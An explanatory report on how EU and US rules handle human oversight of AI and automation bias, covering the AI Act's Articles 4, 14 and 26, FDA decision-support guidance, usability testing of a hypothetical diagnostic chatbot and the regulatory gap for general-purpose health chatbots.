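*AI literacy*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains the new duty. The duty covers staff who use general-purpose chatbots at work, but employers don't have to use a standard course or issue certificates. The regulator advises employers to record who attended training, what it covered and how long it lasted, and to evaluate the training regularly. The evaluation matters most for safety, because an attendance list doesn't show whether anyone learned to catch an error.

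Before the Omnibus, the European Commission warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. That fits the evidence that general warnings have little effect.

### Human oversight of high-risk systems

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many AI medical devices and software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

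- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override that output
- stop the system

Most of this list matches the steps a user must take to catch an error. The power to override is essential. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, as the students in Skitka's experiment showed.

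Article 14 contains much less about whether the overseer can judge the case itself. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Competence is a better test than seniority because years of experience are a poor predictor of who benefits from AI. But the deployer has to decide what counts as competence, and a hospital may well accept a job title as proof of it.

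Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the causes of automation bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility. Suppose a tired junior doctor accepts an AI system's false alarm because a heatmap makes it look convincing. The provider designed the heatmap, and the hospital set the doctor's hours. Each could meet its own obligations without testing how the heatmap affects tired doctors.

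Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. Suppose each person would confirm 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. If the same lookalikes fool both people, both will confirm 30%, so the second check doesn't help. The software will tend to suggest lookalikes, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

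### When the high-risk duties apply

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14 but postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Even then, the new duties generally don't apply to a model already on the market until the provider significantly changes its design. This is a reasonable way to avoid recertifying old products, but it assumes that the risk stays the same if the software does, which may not be true if users lose skill.

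The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit some duties for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this could affect Article 14 but not Article 26. A manufacturer might then follow medical device rules instead of Article 14, but the hospital would still have to assign competent people.

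### Decision support in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA interprets that exclusion in guidance it reissued on 29 January 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but the four conditions come from the law. To qualify, software must:

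1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings
2. work from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines
3. support or make recommendations to a health care professional
4. enable that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it

The first condition rules out software that reads mammograms, brain scans or heart tracings, however well its users can check it. The fourth condition therefore matters most for tools that work from text, such as a language model that suggests diagnoses from a patient's notes. At an FDA town hall in March 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an official said such a tool could meet the fourth condition if it sufficiently enabled independent review.

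The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends telling the professional when patient information is missing or unexpected. This is probably the most useful item during treatment, because a doctor who learns that the software had no kidney results knows what to check. She couldn't tell whether today's dose is wrong from a summary of how the developers trained the model.

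The prescribing experiment and the test of GPT-4's explanations on radiologists both suggested that people who can review a recommendation don't always do it well.

In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because the professional probably won't have time to review the advice. A tool that predicts someone's long-term risk of heart disease might meet it, but one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours would not. The FDA claims that urgency worsens automation bias, citing one conference paper from 2004.

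It is sensible to treat urgent advice more strictly, but having time is not enough to make users safe. The AI-trained doctors in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case, and planted errors still lowered their scores. (The trial didn't test the kind of explanation the FDA recommends, so it is only indirect evidence against the fourth condition.)

The FDA also recognises errors of omission, but reviewing the basis for a recommendation does little to prevent them, particularly when software gives only one recommendation. The FDA says such software fails the third condition, but it doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. If the software wrongly leaves out an alternative, a user who can't think of it will have no reason to doubt the option given.

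### Patients and carers

Software that makes recommendations to patients or carers fails the third condition, so the FDA counts it as a device. One of the FDA's examples is software that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. Software that gives the same advice could therefore be regulated as a device if it is for patients but not if it is for doctors.

This broadly fits the evidence on who can check medical advice. But a professional licence is a rough measure of expertise, since a heart surgeon may know little more than some patients about an unusual rash. The FDA allows for finer distinctions by asking developers to identify the intended professional user and write explanations that this person can understand.

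The FDA won't necessarily review a product before it goes on sale, even if the product counts as a device. It applies its existing policies to patient software, including a more lenient one for low-risk wellness products.

### Testing each group of users

IEC 62366-1, the international standard for medical device usability, requires manufacturers to describe a device's intended users and where they will use it. Manufacturers must identify mistakes that could cause harm, then test the finished design in scenarios where those mistakes could happen. The standard separates users into groups when differences such as age or expertise are likely to affect how well they use the device.

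The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Participants should resemble real users and receive only the training that real users would get. The tests focus on critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all.

This approach accounts for differences between users better than a rule based on job titles does. But testers can easily miss over-reliance in a usability test, because a doctor who reads a wrong recommendation and follows it has used the software as its manufacturer intended. To detect over-reliance, testers have to include wrong advice deliberately.

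Consider a chatbot that suggests causes of sudden double vision, intended for neurologists, junior doctors and patients. A test could look like this:

| | Neurologists | Junior doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Case notes | Case notes, with interruptions | A story they must describe in their own words |
| Training | The hospital's usual training | The hospital's usual training | None |
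| Decision to score | Diagnosis and urgent tests | Diagnosis, urgent tests and whether to call a senior | Whether to seek care, and how soon |
| Error most worth testing | A rare cause missing from a good list | Stroke missing from a plausible list | Reassurance after an incomplete description |

Each group should also see correct advice and false alarms. Before seeing any advice, they should record what they would do. The patients' story shouldn't be a neat list of symptoms, because they could copy it into the chatbot, which would hide the problem of what real patients leave out.

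Suppose the chatbot omits stroke, and 14 of 15 neurologists, 11 of 15 junior doctors and 6 of 15 patients still make a safe decision, or 69% of all participants. But if 980 of every 1,000 real users are patients, 15 junior doctors and five neurologists, only about 41% of users would make a safe decision. The manufacturer should report each group separately and redesign the chatbot for patients, perhaps by having it ask about warning signs of stroke before it suggests any cause.

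Fifteen people are enough to reveal many common problems but too few to measure how often they occur. A mistake that 10% of users make has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people. If none of the 15 makes a particular mistake, as many as 18% of users could still plausibly make it. In the invented test, the share of patients who decide safely could be from about 16% to 68%. Estimating that share to within 5 percentage points would take about 370 patients.

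Decision-support software that doesn't meet the definition of a device may never go through such a test. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether professionals can review the advice independently, but it told the town hall that it had no specific recommendations on what kind of testing to use.

### The case for a qualified human

A qualified person can use information that the AI system never received, such as how ill a patient looks. Professionals also have duties to their patients and can lose their licence. Regulators can check a licence much more cheaply than they can test everyone who uses a system.

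Experts often catch errors that novices miss, so a rule that put a novice in charge because experts are imperfect would make patients less safe.

A qualification doesn't guarantee that someone will catch an AI's errors. Even physicians trained in AI follow wrong advice, and the experienced mammogram readers did badly when the AI missed a cancer. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it. If a developer releases a less accurate system because a doctor will review its output, the review could leave patients worse off.

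Both points are right, and they suggest requiring qualifications as a minimum and then measuring which of the system's errors qualified people catch. A small clinic couldn't easily run its own tests, but a manufacturer could test several groups of professionals on the system's known errors and publish the results. The clinic could then see whether professionals like its own staff caught those errors.

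### General-purpose chatbots

A patient at home who asks a chatbot about a symptom falls outside most of these rules. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so nobody has to train them under Article 4 or assign a competent person to oversee the answer under Article 26.

The provider may also have no duties under Article 14. For health advice, this depends largely on whether the chatbot counts as a medical device, which depends on its intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that presents its chatbot as a general assistant can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules even if many people ask it about their health. Article 14 covers foreseeable misuse, but only for systems that are already high-risk.

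Intended use is also central to how the United States defines a medical device. An app sold to patients for diagnosing rashes is fairly clearly a device, but it is much less clear whether a general chatbot that diagnoses a rash when asked is one.

The gap is smaller at work. A hospital whose doctors consult a general chatbot still has to support their AI literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act. If it adapts the chatbot for diagnosis, it may take on a provider's duties. Consumer protection and product safety laws also apply to chatbots in the EU.

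Regulators could close more of the gap by looking at how people use a chatbot. OpenAI's own count of weekly health users makes it hard to argue that such use is unforeseeable. But a rule that treated every product that answers health questions as a medical device could also cover search engines, and might lead companies to block useful answers. A narrower rule could require providers of widely used chatbots to test health advice with lay people who describe their symptoms in their own words, and to publish how often those people make unsafe decisions.
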